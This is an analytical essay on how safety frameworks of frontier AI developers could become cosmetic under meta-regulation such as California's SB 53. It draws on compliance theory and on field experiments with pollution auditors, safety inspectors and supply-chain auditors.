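# Cosmetic compliance and paper systems in the regulation of frontier AI developers

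## What meta-regulation asks of firms, and how compliance becomes cosmetic

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes in twenty pages how the company assesses and limits the gravest risks from its AI models. OpenAI wrote it to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of new laws in California and the European Union. Anyone can read the company's commitments, but it is much harder for outsiders to know whether its staff follow them.

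Some laws require a firm to write its own system for controlling a risk, and the authorities then check that the system exists and that the firm follows it. Food processors, chemical plants and oil refineries have worked under such laws for years, and researchers have found firms among them whose systems satisfied auditors without changing how the work was done. In September 2025, California passed a law of this type for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Could their compliance also become cosmetic, and how would anyone outside the companies notice?

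### Regulating a firm's own system

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer 2003) distinguishes regulation that applies when a firm plans, when it acts, and when its activity produces results. Workplace safety regulation includes examples of each.

Some rules prescribe a specific measure. US federal regulations require the top rail of a guardrail to be 42 inches above the walking surface, plus or minus 3 inches (eCFR), and an inspector can check compliance with a tape measure. Other rules prescribe a result and leave the method open. For example, an employer may meet a limit on workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical with better ventilation or a different process, and the inspector checks the result by sampling the air.

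Management-based regulation, Coglianese and Lazer's term, regulates how firms plan. Their workplace example is the process safety management standard that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted in 1992, after the 1984 accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. An employer covered by the standard must analyse what could go wrong in each process that uses the listed chemicals, rank the processes by danger, and identify what would reduce the hazards. It must then write operating procedures, certify them every year and arrange a compliance audit every three years. The employer chooses the alarms, the control equipment and the training. An inspector has to judge the quality of the employer's analysis, a different skill from measuring a rail. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 report by Congress's General Accounting Office on a similar regime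 for meat plants, which found that the government had inspectors in every plant but that they typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plans.

Meta-regulation is the broader term for regulation that oversees a firm's own system for controlling risk instead of prescribing each measure. Haines's *Regulatory Failures and Regulatory Solutions* describes a version in which the regulator sets the goal, including how much risk is acceptable, and the firm devises the means. Under self-regulation, the firm answers to nobody else for either. Haines's main example is the safety case, which European regulators developed after disasters at the Piper Alpha oil platform and at Seveso in Italy. The operator of a refinery or chemical plant must show the regulator that its plan reduces the risk to an acceptable level, obtain approval, and accept monitoring afterwards. Haines places this at the intensive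 end of meta-regulation, and it requires a lot of expert work from both the regulator and the operator.

Meta-regulation is demanding, but Coglianese and Lazer argue that it suits problems where authorities cannot easily measure the outcome, and where firms differ too much, or change too fast, for one prescribed technology to fit them all. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions. The catastrophes that legislators fear are rare or have never happened, so there is no accident rate to track, and the technology changes within months. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of California's law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) add that the companies hold much of the relevant expertise. They describe the law as trusting developers to design their own risk management while government bodies verify the claims. But the conditions that make meta-regulation suitable also make verification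 hard, since a regulator who could easily measure the risk would have less need of the firm's system.

### Cosmetic compliance and its relatives

The term cosmetic compliance comes from American corporate law. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), Krawiec examined rules that reduce or remove a company's liability for misconduct if it can show an "effective" internal compliance programme. She objected that firms can easily copy the visible features of an effective programme, while courts and regulators struggle to establish whether it worked, particularly after misconduct has occurred. A firm that profits from prohibited conduct can therefore adopt a programme and continue the conduct. Cosmetic compliance, in this sense, means compliance structures that reduce a firm's legal or reputational exposure without reducing the harmful conduct they address. Krawiec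 did not think all programmes were cosmetic, and she granted that most managers are probably genuinely committed to preventing violations.

Firms also have motives other than legal liability. Coglianese and Lazer observe that firms may adopt voluntary management guidelines as a public relations exercise, especially where nobody enforces them. Frontier developers' safety policies also began as voluntary commitments.

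Several narrower terms describe how a system becomes empty, which can happen without any plan to deceive. A paper system is a management system that exists in documents and records but does not guide the work, as when the permit procedure sits in a binder that the night shift has never opened. Box-ticking can involve plenty of real activity, but it means completing required steps only to record them as done, whatever they reveal or change, as when a manager signs forty hazard assessments in an afternoon. A firm's internal risk function is the people whose job is to assess risk and challenge the business, such as risk officers, internal auditors and safety review boards. It is captured when they lose their independence and serve the decisions they are meant to check. A captured safety board still meets and keeps minutes, but none of its members expects to stop a product release.

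Sociologists of organisations use a broader concept, decoupling, for a lasting gap between what an organisation professes and what it does or achieves. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two forms of it. Policy-practice decoupling is a gap between formal policy and actual practice. An AI developer would be an example if its policy required tests for dangerous biological knowledge before every release, but its product team routinely released first and tested later. Means-ends decoupling is a gap between a practice and the goal it is meant to serve. This would occur if the developer ran every test on schedule, but the tests were multiple-choice biology questions that revealed little about whether a novice could make a pathogen with the model's help.

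An auditor who compares conduct with policy can catch the late tests but would not flag the multiple-choice questions, because the developer did what it had promised.

### Four cases that are easy to confuse

A safety system can disappoint without being cosmetic. The table compares cosmetic compliance with three other cases and shows what someone outside the firm would probably see in each.

| Case | Inside the firm | What an outsider sees |
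|---|---|---|
| Open breach | The firm does not do what its policy requires and makes little effort to hide it | Public facts that contradict the policy, such as a product release without the promised report |
| Cosmetic compliance | The firm produces the documents and completes the steps, and the risky conduct continues | Complete, punctual documents and no known decision that the system changed |
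| Sincere compliance with a system that does not work | Staff follow the policy in earnest, but the measures do not reduce the risk | Complete, punctual documents, perhaps some costly delays, and still the incidents that the system should prevent |
| A real system, badly documented | Staff control the risk well and keep poor records | Thin, late or inconsistent documents that resemble a breach, alongside staff who can explain and demonstrate what they did |

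Open breach is the easiest to establish, since checking two public documents against the relevant dates may be enough. Cosmetic compliance and sincere failure are harder to tell apart. Harm alone cannot distinguish them, because under the federal sentencing guidelines that Krawiec discusses, failure to prevent an offence does not by itself prove a compliance programme ineffective. The absence of harm does not help much with catastrophic risk either, because a year without a catastrophe is compatible with every row of the table. The two differ in whether the system's findings ever alter a decision against the firm's immediate interest, and most of the evidence on that is in internal records.

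Poor documentation can also make a firm look less safe than it is. A reviewer who grades firms on their paperwork will rank a firm with a cosmetic system above a safer firm that documents its work badly.

The labels fit parts of a system better than whole companies. A developer might have serious controls on cyberattacks and cosmetic ones on another risk. It might also admit that a part is unfinished. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes the company's approach to harmful manipulation, such as the use of models in influence operations, as exploratory, and sets out no capability tiers for that risk as it does for the others. An outsider may think this inadequate, but it isn't cosmetic compliance, because the company has disclosed the gap.

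### How California makes a company's own framework binding

Anyone checking a frontier developer works mainly from safety frameworks, evaluation reports and compliance reviews. A safety framework, such as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is the developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. When OpenAI (2026) announced its newer Frontier Governance Framework, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The split between the two frameworks has since been disputed. An evaluation report, also called a system card, model card or risk report, is published with a model and gives test results and the developer's judgement of the risk. In a compliance review, someone other than those responsible examines whether the developer follows its own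 framework. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI mentions "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" but does not name a reviewer or promise to publish the results.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, made following the framework a legal duty. Its main obligations fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve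 the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and internal governance. The developer must review it at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. It must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. The report, which may be part of a system card, summarises the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models,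 and the public does not see these summaries.

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and prohibits large developers from making such statements about compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that breaks its framework, misleads the public or fails to publish a required document faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Companies may not retaliate against employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting violations to the Attorney General.

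New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count New York and Illinois among the states where SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks. The safety chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also seems similar, judging by OpenAI's description of a safety and security framework with a public summary, model reports and a plan to remedy any non-adherence.

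California's SB 53 is a light form of meta-regulation. According to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shortly before the bill passed, it prescribes no particular standards for what developers disclose. Legislators had also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. A regulator must approve a safety case, but no official has to approve a framework under SB 53, and the statute sets no acceptable level of risk. SB 53 therefore prohibits policy-practice decoupling but largely permits means-ends decoupling, unless a developer makes misleading claims about the risk.

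The wording of the framework therefore matters a great deal. OpenAI says that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", and a company that consulted nobody would still comply with that sentence. It also says that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds sufficient safeguards. This is a real constraint, but it depends on the company's own judgement of what is acceptable. Coglianese and Lazer anticipated this problem, warning that firms will tend to write plans that minimise their own costs where a regulator cannot evaluate the planning.

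Their model also helps explain when a penalty would change a firm's decision. Let *M* be the firm's payoff from carrying out a measure it has already planned, negative if the measure costs more than it returns, and let *P₂* be the expected penalty for planning the measure but not carrying it out. The planning costs are already spent, so the firm goes ahead when *M* > −*P₂*. If the Attorney General had a one-in-four chance of detecting a single violation and obtained the full $1 million, *P₂* would be $250,000, and the fine alone would not justify any measure with a higher net cost. For a company just over the revenue threshold, even the full penalty is about 0.2 percent of a year's sales, and postponing a major release could easily cost more.

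This probably understates the deterrent, since violations can multiply and a public lawsuit would damage a company's standing with customers and investors. Some firms also follow their plans without any threat. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals requires firms to plan reductions but not to carry them out, yet in one survey cited by Coglianese and Lazer, about 80 percent of facilities said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. However, the planning had often shown that those projects would benefit the firm, and a developer has less incentive to adopt a safety measure that delays a profitable model.

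## Theory: why firms build systems that satisfy auditors and change little

It is easy to understand why a firm would skip a safety measure to save money, but harder to explain why firms spend heavily on compliance, hire sincere people to run it, and go on working much as before. *Cultures of Compliance* (Langevoort, 2016) quotes a compliance officer who knew the firm had a sizeable programme but admitted, "We just don't know if it works." Sociologists and legal scholars offer four explanations for such programmes, which differ on who benefits and on what an observer should expect to find inside the firm.

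### Structures that make an organisation look responsible

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations have so many departments, policies and programmes because society expects them, even though researchers keep finding that staff break the rules and ignore the decisions. A company needs a safety department and No Smoking signs to avoid looking negligent, whether or not anyone enforces the signs. It may commission economic forecasts that nobody reads, and if its plans fail, managers can cite the forecasts to show that they decided prudently. Such structures win support from investors, courts and the public regardless of their effect on the work.

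Rules and practice diverge because general rules often fit particular cases badly, and rules from different sources conflict. Enforcing every rule and measuring every result would mostly create a public record of failures, so managers leave the work to professionals, keep goals vague and avoid collecting data on results. Hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's example, treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates. Accrediting bodies, boards and government agencies cooperate by accepting credentials at face value. This can continue without anyone lying because everyone assumes that everyone else is doing the job properly, which Meyer and Rowan call a logic of confidence.

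Paper systems should be most common where outsiders struggle to judge the product. Meyer and Rowan point out that a customer or an official can inspect a car, but that it is harder to discredit a high school graduate through legal action. They place research and development units closer to schools than to car factories in this respect. A customer can check the software an AI model writes, but an official will find it harder to judge whether the model could help someone cause a catastrophe.

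Meyer and Rowan predict that organisations in the same industry will look alike on paper, differ widely in practice and try to minimise inspection. Similar safety frameworks would be weak evidence for their theory, because SB 53 prescribes the subjects a framework must cover and developers may copy each other's good ideas. The evidence would be stronger if the same written procedure, such as a risk review before release, regularly stopped work at one company and approved everything at another. Resistance to inspection would also fit the theory, although developers have genuine secrets to protect.

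### Gaps in the law, and who fills them

Krawiec gives self-interest a larger role. She compares a statute to an incomplete contract, because legislators cannot foresee every case and sometimes choose vague words to avoid blame. Courts also cannot verify some things that matter, such as how hard a firm tried.

The firm's managers and their advisers are then the first to work out what the law requires in practice. Managers want to disturb the business as little as possible. Lawyers, consultants and compliance staff gain from remedies that require their services, such as manuals and training courses. They also gain when clients overestimate the legal danger. One management journal warned in 1984 of an "explosion" of lawsuits over wrongful dismissal, but a later study by the research institute RAND put the annual cost of jury trials at $2.56 per worker. An interpretation that suits both managers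 and advisers spreads through newsletters and workshops until it becomes the industry standard. When a case reaches court, the judge has little time or expertise to assess whether the standard works, and often judges the firm by it.

Krawiec's main example is the internal grievance procedure, through which employees can complain of discrimination to their own employer. Title VII, the American law against discrimination at work, did not specify how an employer could prove that it had complied. Krawiec uses a study by Lauren Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger, who read what personnel, management and legal journals published on the subject between 1964 and 1989. Contributors promised that a grievance procedure would keep complaints out of court and impress judges if a complaint got there anyway. Neither promise had much basis. Before a 1986 Supreme Court decision, employers had raised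 the procedure as a defence in only thirteen discrimination cases, and only six of the courts showed any willingness to consider it.

Employers adopted the procedures anyway. In the 1986 case, the Supreme Court found a bank's procedure inadequate but suggested that a better one might have protected it from a harassment claim. Edelman and her co-authors counted 116 later cases in which employers raised the defence. In 91 percent of them the court indicated that a well-structured procedure could shield an employer, and in 36 percent the procedure did so. By following the journals' advice, which was wrong when it was given, employers helped make it correct. In 1998 the Supreme Court established a formal defence based on such procedures.

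If Krawiec is correct, the meaning of a vague legal duty will move towards what firms already do, especially measures that leave managers' discretion intact. SB 53 would be an example if courts accepted the tests that most large developers run as an adequate assessment of catastrophic risk, without asking whether the tests predict anything. A ruling that a common practice falls short would be evidence against her view, and she acknowledges that courts have ruled this way several times on customs in other industries. She also accepts that private interpretation can do good, as when Silicon Valley lawyers developed useful norms for venture capital that later spread across the country.

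### Work that leaves a trace

A firm that takes its audits seriously can also end up with a system that changes little. *The Audit Society* (Power, 1999) attributes the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control. Organisations meet these demands by formalising their work so that auditors can check it, and they absorb the auditors' values in the process, often with harmful results.

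Suppose an AI developer's safety team learns most from improvised attempts to make a model misbehave and from arguments with the engineers who built it. Neither leaves much of a record. An auditor asks for test logs and signed reviews, so the team spends more time on those, and the next audit goes better. After a few rounds, new hires think their job is to produce logs. The records are accurate and nobody meant to deceive anyone, but the team now finds fewer problems.

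Power (2021), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, concentrates on that last step, the change in people. He argues that theories of legitimacy explain why organisations adopt doubtful practices, but are less able to explain how adoption happens and why the practices keep growing despite wide criticism. His answer is that producing an audit trail disposes people to keep producing it. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, presents this model as a reply to critics of his original thesis. He does not regard auditing as inherently harmful and says it may add value. For instance, a tester who has to write down what she expects before running a test may notice a surprise that she would otherwise have explained away.

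Meyer and Rowan predict that daily work will continue much as before under an audit, because managers keep it out of the auditor's sight. Power predicts that the work will shift considerably toward whatever the auditor can check. A researcher could test these predictions by following a team before and after an auditor adds an item to the checklist. If Power is right, the team will do more recorded work and less unrecorded work, even at a firm with no wish to cut costs, and the result would be means-ends decoupling.

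### Plans for disasters that nobody can manage

Some plans are hollow because no one knows how to do what they describe. The sociologist Lee Clarke called such plans fantasy documents in *Mission Improbable* (1999), a book about plans for cleaning up enormous oil spills, evacuating the area around a nuclear power plant and recovering from nuclear war. The planners had little or no relevant experience, but officials and the public wanted to hear that somebody was in control. The planners therefore treated the unfamiliar event as a larger version of a familiar one, planning for a vast spill on the open sea as if it were a small spill in a harbour. The resulting document looks like a technical plan, but its main effect is to reassure people.

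Krawiec describes firms that could do better but find it cheaper not to, whereas Clarke describes planners who may have no better measure available, so neither a larger budget nor a stricter auditor would help. On Clarke's account, such planners would write detailed, confident plans for events that nobody has ever controlled, and support them with analogies instead of trials.

An outsider can check whether a safety framework is a fantasy document by asking what evidence supports each step. A developer that has rehearsed shutting down a misbehaving model has some evidence that it can do so, but it may have none that it could recover a model that has copied itself to computers elsewhere. Planning for an unprecedented event can still be worthwhile, and an untested plan becomes a fantasy document only when the developer presents it as a working capability. OpenAI, by contrast, admits that its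 approach to manipulation is exploratory.

### When a cosmetic system is the cheaper choice

A firm that does calculate faces a simpler problem. Suppose that real practice costs it *R* and a cosmetic system costs *C*. An auditor sees through the cosmetic system with probability *q*, and detection costs the firm *L*. The cosmetic system then has an expected cost of *C* + *qL*, and the firm prefers it whenever

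*C* + *qL* < *R*.

With *R* = 100, *C* = 10 and *L* = 300, pretending saves 90, so real practice costs less only if *q* exceeds 90/300, or 0.30. If *L* is less than *R* − *C*, pretending costs less even when the auditor catches it every time. The model assumes that *C* is smaller than *R*. Krawiec's *Organizational Misconduct* gives some support for this, arguing that comprehensive compliance structures are costly, but far less costly than changing how the business operates.

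Two additions make the model more realistic. Real practice may benefit the firm itself, for example by preventing accidents, and *V* can stand for that benefit. Auditors also make mistakes in the other direction, so let *f* be the probability that an auditor condemns a real system, perhaps because the firm documents it badly. Real practice now pays when

*q* > *f* + (*R* − *V* − *C*)/*L*.

The table keeps *R* at 100 and *C* at 10.

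| Situation | *L* | *V* | *f* | Detection rate above which real practice pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Smaller loss on detection | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Loss smaller than the saving | 80 | 0 | 0 | None is high enough |
| Firm benefits from real practice | 300 | 40 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Auditor condemns one real system in ten | 300 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The false alarms matter because Krawiec claims that courts cannot tell effective systems from imitations. In the model, this means that *q* equals *f*. Increasing the penalty *L* then affects honest and dishonest firms equally, so no increase makes real practice the better choice.

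Krawiec therefore proposes strict vicarious liability, under which a firm pays for harm caused by its staff's misconduct, however good its compliance programme looked. Critics reply that such a firm would stop looking for misconduct, since whatever it found could become evidence against it. Krawiec thinks the law can address this by keeping some internal findings out of court, and by reducing penalties for firms that can show their system uncovered wrongdoing and they punished those responsible. Her remedy suits frequent, moderate harms better than catastrophes, because a company cannot pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

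Now let *L* be SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation. Suppose real testing for some danger requires five researchers at $400,000 a year each, and a paper version costs $100,000. The paper version saves $1.9 million, which is more than the penalty, so even certain detection would not deter the company. If a court found ten violations and imposed the maximum for each, *L* would be $10 million, and a detection rate above 0.19 would be enough to deter it.

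The company probably risks larger losses than the fine, though. Its reputation would suffer, people harmed by a model could bring claims, and researchers who joined because of its safety promises could resign. An accident could also ruin the company. If the company is worth $100 billion and real testing lowers the yearly chance of such an accident by one in ten thousand, its owners should be willing to pay up to $10 million a year for that testing, even if no one audits them.

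That calculation is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody can measure a change of one in ten thousand in the chance of an event that has never happened, and an executive who would rather not delay a release can easily believe that the benefit is zero. The owners also can't lose more than the company is worth, even if the harm to everyone else is greater. Langevoort's ideal programme is the one a rational firm would build if its expected punishment equalled the full social cost of the violation, and he finds wide agreement that firms' expected punishment is lower than that. He cites an estimate by Jonathan Karpoff and colleagues that average American penalties for foreign bribery were nine times too low, given how rarely the authorities detect it. Managers may face even weaker incentives than firms, since a manager whose bonus depends on this year's release bears the cost of a delay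 at once, and a successor may be in charge when the penalty arrives.

Detection and penalties also vary by subject, and Martinez (2026) argues in *Purpose-Driven Compliance* that compliance programmes vary with them. Firms have built programmes almost uniformly where authorities have been active, as with bribery, money laundering and privacy, although these priorities often do not match a firm's main risks. In 2012 the bank HSBC paid $1.256 billion to avoid prosecution over money laundering. A year after that agreement expired, it agreed to pay more than $100 million to resolve fraud charges. This suggests that a heavy penalty for one kind of misconduct need not prevent another, but it does not prove that HSBC's compliance was cosmetic, because a very large bank will commit some violations under any system. An AI developer that behaves as Martinez describes would concentrate on the dangers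 that officials ask about.

### When words adopted for show begin to bind

These explanations mostly treat the gap between policy and practice as stable, but other research describes how it can close. Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) examines an American elementary school where a new principal began to enforce accountability rules that had previously had little effect on classroom teaching. Teaching became closely tied to the rules, a process Hallett calls recoupling, and the teachers experienced it as turmoil. *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, 2013) argues that a company's statements about its social responsibility can help produce the conduct they describe, even if they are not yet true.

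An AI developer might go through the same process. It promises to test every model before release, partly to please legislators, and hires people to run the tests. Some of them take the job because they believe the promise. If a manager proposes to release a model first and test it later, they can cite the company's own policy in objecting. Journalists, customers and, under SB 53, the Attorney General can also cite it against the company. In the cost model, publishing the promise raises both *q* and *L*, until breaking it would cost the company more than keeping it.

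Meyer and Rowan anticipated part of this argument. They wrote that people who publicly express confidence in an organisation also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes, and that the resulting confidence is "in no way fraudulent." They were less hopeful about organisations that promise reform, because promising reform makes the present arrangements look illegitimate. Defenders of aspirational talk consider this useful because it pushes the organisation to change.

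Krawiec's main example also offers some support for recoupling. Grievance procedures had almost no effect on complaints to courts and agencies, but they increased complaints inside the firm. She thinks this probably happened because employees felt more comfortable asserting their rights, not because discrimination had grown. If so, procedures that employers adopted largely for legal protection changed how employees behaved. The finding shows that people can come to use a system adopted for show, but nobody knows whether the procedures reduced discrimination.

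Recoupling also requires a policy precise enough for staff to quote without fear of retaliation. SB 53's whistleblower protections help, but a binding policy also gives the company's lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may", which would leave staff with no firm commitment to hold the company to.

The two sides disagree most clearly about what happens when policy and practice conflict. If recoupling is at work, the company will change its practice, by delaying a release or paying for a safeguard that the policy requires, and will do so more often as the policy ages. If the policy is for show, the company will rewrite it, reinterpret it or quietly ignore it whenever it becomes burdensome. One revision proves little, because the developer may have learned that a test was useless, but a series of revisions that each removed an obstacle just before a release would be much harder to explain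 innocently. The careers of employees who cite the policy to oppose a launch are also evidence, because if they tend to leave, others will soon stop citing it.

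## Experiments on auditors and inspectors

In the cost model, a developer gains from a cosmetic system when auditors rarely detect it. How often they detect it depends on their skill and on what they gain or lose by reporting a problem. The best evidence on this comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory chooses and pays its own audit firm. The auditors visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gas, and send their report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The written rules were strict. Auditors needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify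 anyone who filed inaccurate reports.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and factories all told them the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about $800, so some auditors were presumably not taking the measurements. Officials did little more than formally review the reports. Because none of these groups trusted the audits, the mutual trust that Meyer and Rowan describe cannot explain why the system lasted.

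The researchers worked with the regulator to test new audit rules in a sample of 473 plants, mostly textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 under the new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks, measuring the same pollutants at the same spot. In the second year, the fee also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

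Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants audited under the old rules. The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors had reported 73 percent of plants as between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, and only 7 percent as above it. In the repeat readings, 19 percent of plants were in that band and 59 percent were above the limit.

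The evidence of lying is that the auditors' readings clustered just under the limit and the repeat readings did not. Clustering alone would not prove that anyone lied, because factories might have cleaned up just enough to comply, or the regulator might have set the limit where it suited them, but then the repeat readings would have clustered too. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Duflo and her co-authors suggest that it was cheaper for an auditor to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure and document a very low one, so factories that had done well also went unrecognised under the old system.

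Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 percent, but some continued. Auditors still placed 39 percent of particle readings in the band just under the limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

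About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of organic pollution in water, had a standard deviation of about 203 milligrams per litre at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment, and the limit was 30. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues consider those readings genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

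The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because nearly all the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which were also the most likely to be punished. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70 percent of cases where its own inspectors found readings more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where readings were less than one and a half times the limit. Factories seem to have responded to accurate audits when they expected those audits to lead to penalties.

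### Which reform did the work?

The experiment cannot show the effect of each of the four parts, because every plant under the new rules received all four and every other plant received none. Testing them separately would have required groups of plants with different combinations, and there were too few plants for that to give meaningful results.

Duflo and her co-authors also expected the parts to depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can keep the extra money or return some of it to the client. Checks are a weak incentive if the factory still hires the auditor, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. With random assignment, the auditor no longer depends on the client for work, but at the old fee still couldn't afford to take the measurements.

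Pay for accuracy began only in the second year, when reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the plants under the new rules, relative to the others. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not assign its timing at random, and something else could have changed at those plants at the same time. The Gujarat experiment does not show whether the central pool would work without the other changes. Reports were false under the old rules, even though those rules required qualified auditors and limited how long an audit firm could keep a client.

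### Random safety inspections

Firms do not pay public inspectors, but inspections could still be a formality. Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected firms relative to the others, and injury costs fell by 26 percent. Both estimates are imprecise, with plausible ranges of about 2 to 18 percent for injuries and 8 to 51 percent for costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales or put firms out of business.

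In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) explained that the team used workers' compensation claims instead of the injury logs that employers must keep, because inspections do not change the incentive to record claims. Inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order employers to improve them, so recorded injuries can rise after an inspection even if real injuries fall. In the late 1980s, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after the federal safety agency, OSHA, fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records.

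The US Department of Labor classified the study as non-experimental and rated its evidence on cause and effect as moderate, although Levine compared it to a clinical trial. The researchers had to build the comparison group themselves because they did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn the firms. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms to visit. The department still concluded that inspections probably caused at least part of the improvement, because injuries had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand.

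The same researchers later studied a federal programme that did keep records of its lottery, covering 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, reports in *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* that being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3 percent over about four years. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a difference this large about 7 percent of the time. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, report a larger reduction of 9 percent per inspection over five years.

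Part of the gap probably comes from how the calculations treat workplaces where OSHA did not follow the lottery. OSHA inspected only about 80 percent of the workplaces it had chosen, and within three years it also inspected 24 percent of those it had not. The 3 percent figure is not adjusted for either departure, but it has the advantage that the researchers had committed to the method in advance. Inspections probably reduce injuries, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

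These inspectors visited the workplace, so the studies do not show whether reading the firm's safety manual in an office would have had any effect. The studies also do not show why the visits helped. Levine mentions several possible reasons, including repairs the inspector demanded, information the inspector gave, and managers paying more attention to safety afterwards.

### Which factory auditors report more violations

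Western brands hire private auditors to check whether their suppliers abroad follow rules on child labour, working hours and fire safety. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan under a well-regarded standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows.

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out all the audits between 2004 and 2009, and its auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The researchers compared audits of the same factory, which removes the effect of any factory characteristics that stay constant.

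| Feature of the audit | Difference in reported violations |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent pays, not the brand | 8 percent fewer |
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | 4 percent fewer |
| The team's best-trained member has taken seven more auditing courses | About one more |
| Someone on the team has a graduate degree | No clear difference |
| The team is all women, compared with all men | About 6 percent more |
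| The team is mixed, compared with all men | About 7 percent more |
| The visit is unannounced | No clear difference |

Auditors who had worked longer at the auditing company also reported more violations, although each additional year added less. In *Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014), the researchers argued that results from an earlier version of the study support rotating auditors and not letting firms pay for their own audits.

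The payment result agrees with the Gujarat result, but the evidence for it is weaker. Nobody repeated these audits, so a low count of violations could mean a lenient auditor or a safe factory. Nobody assigned the payer at random either. A brand might pay for audits while a supplier is in trouble and ask the supplier to pay once conditions have improved. Audits paid for by the supplier would then report fewer violations even if every auditor were equally strict. Comparing audits of the same factory over time does not solve this, because the factory itself has changed. Interviews by Short and colleagues suggested that brands did not decide who paid in this way, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out such hidden factors and call for randomised field experiments.

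The same uncertainty applies to the finding that auditors report fewer violations in successive audits of a factory. They reported nearly one fewer violation in the second audit than in the first, and about 1.3 fewer in the third than in the second. Factories may have fixed their problems, or they may have learned what auditors look for.

### What carries over to AI developers

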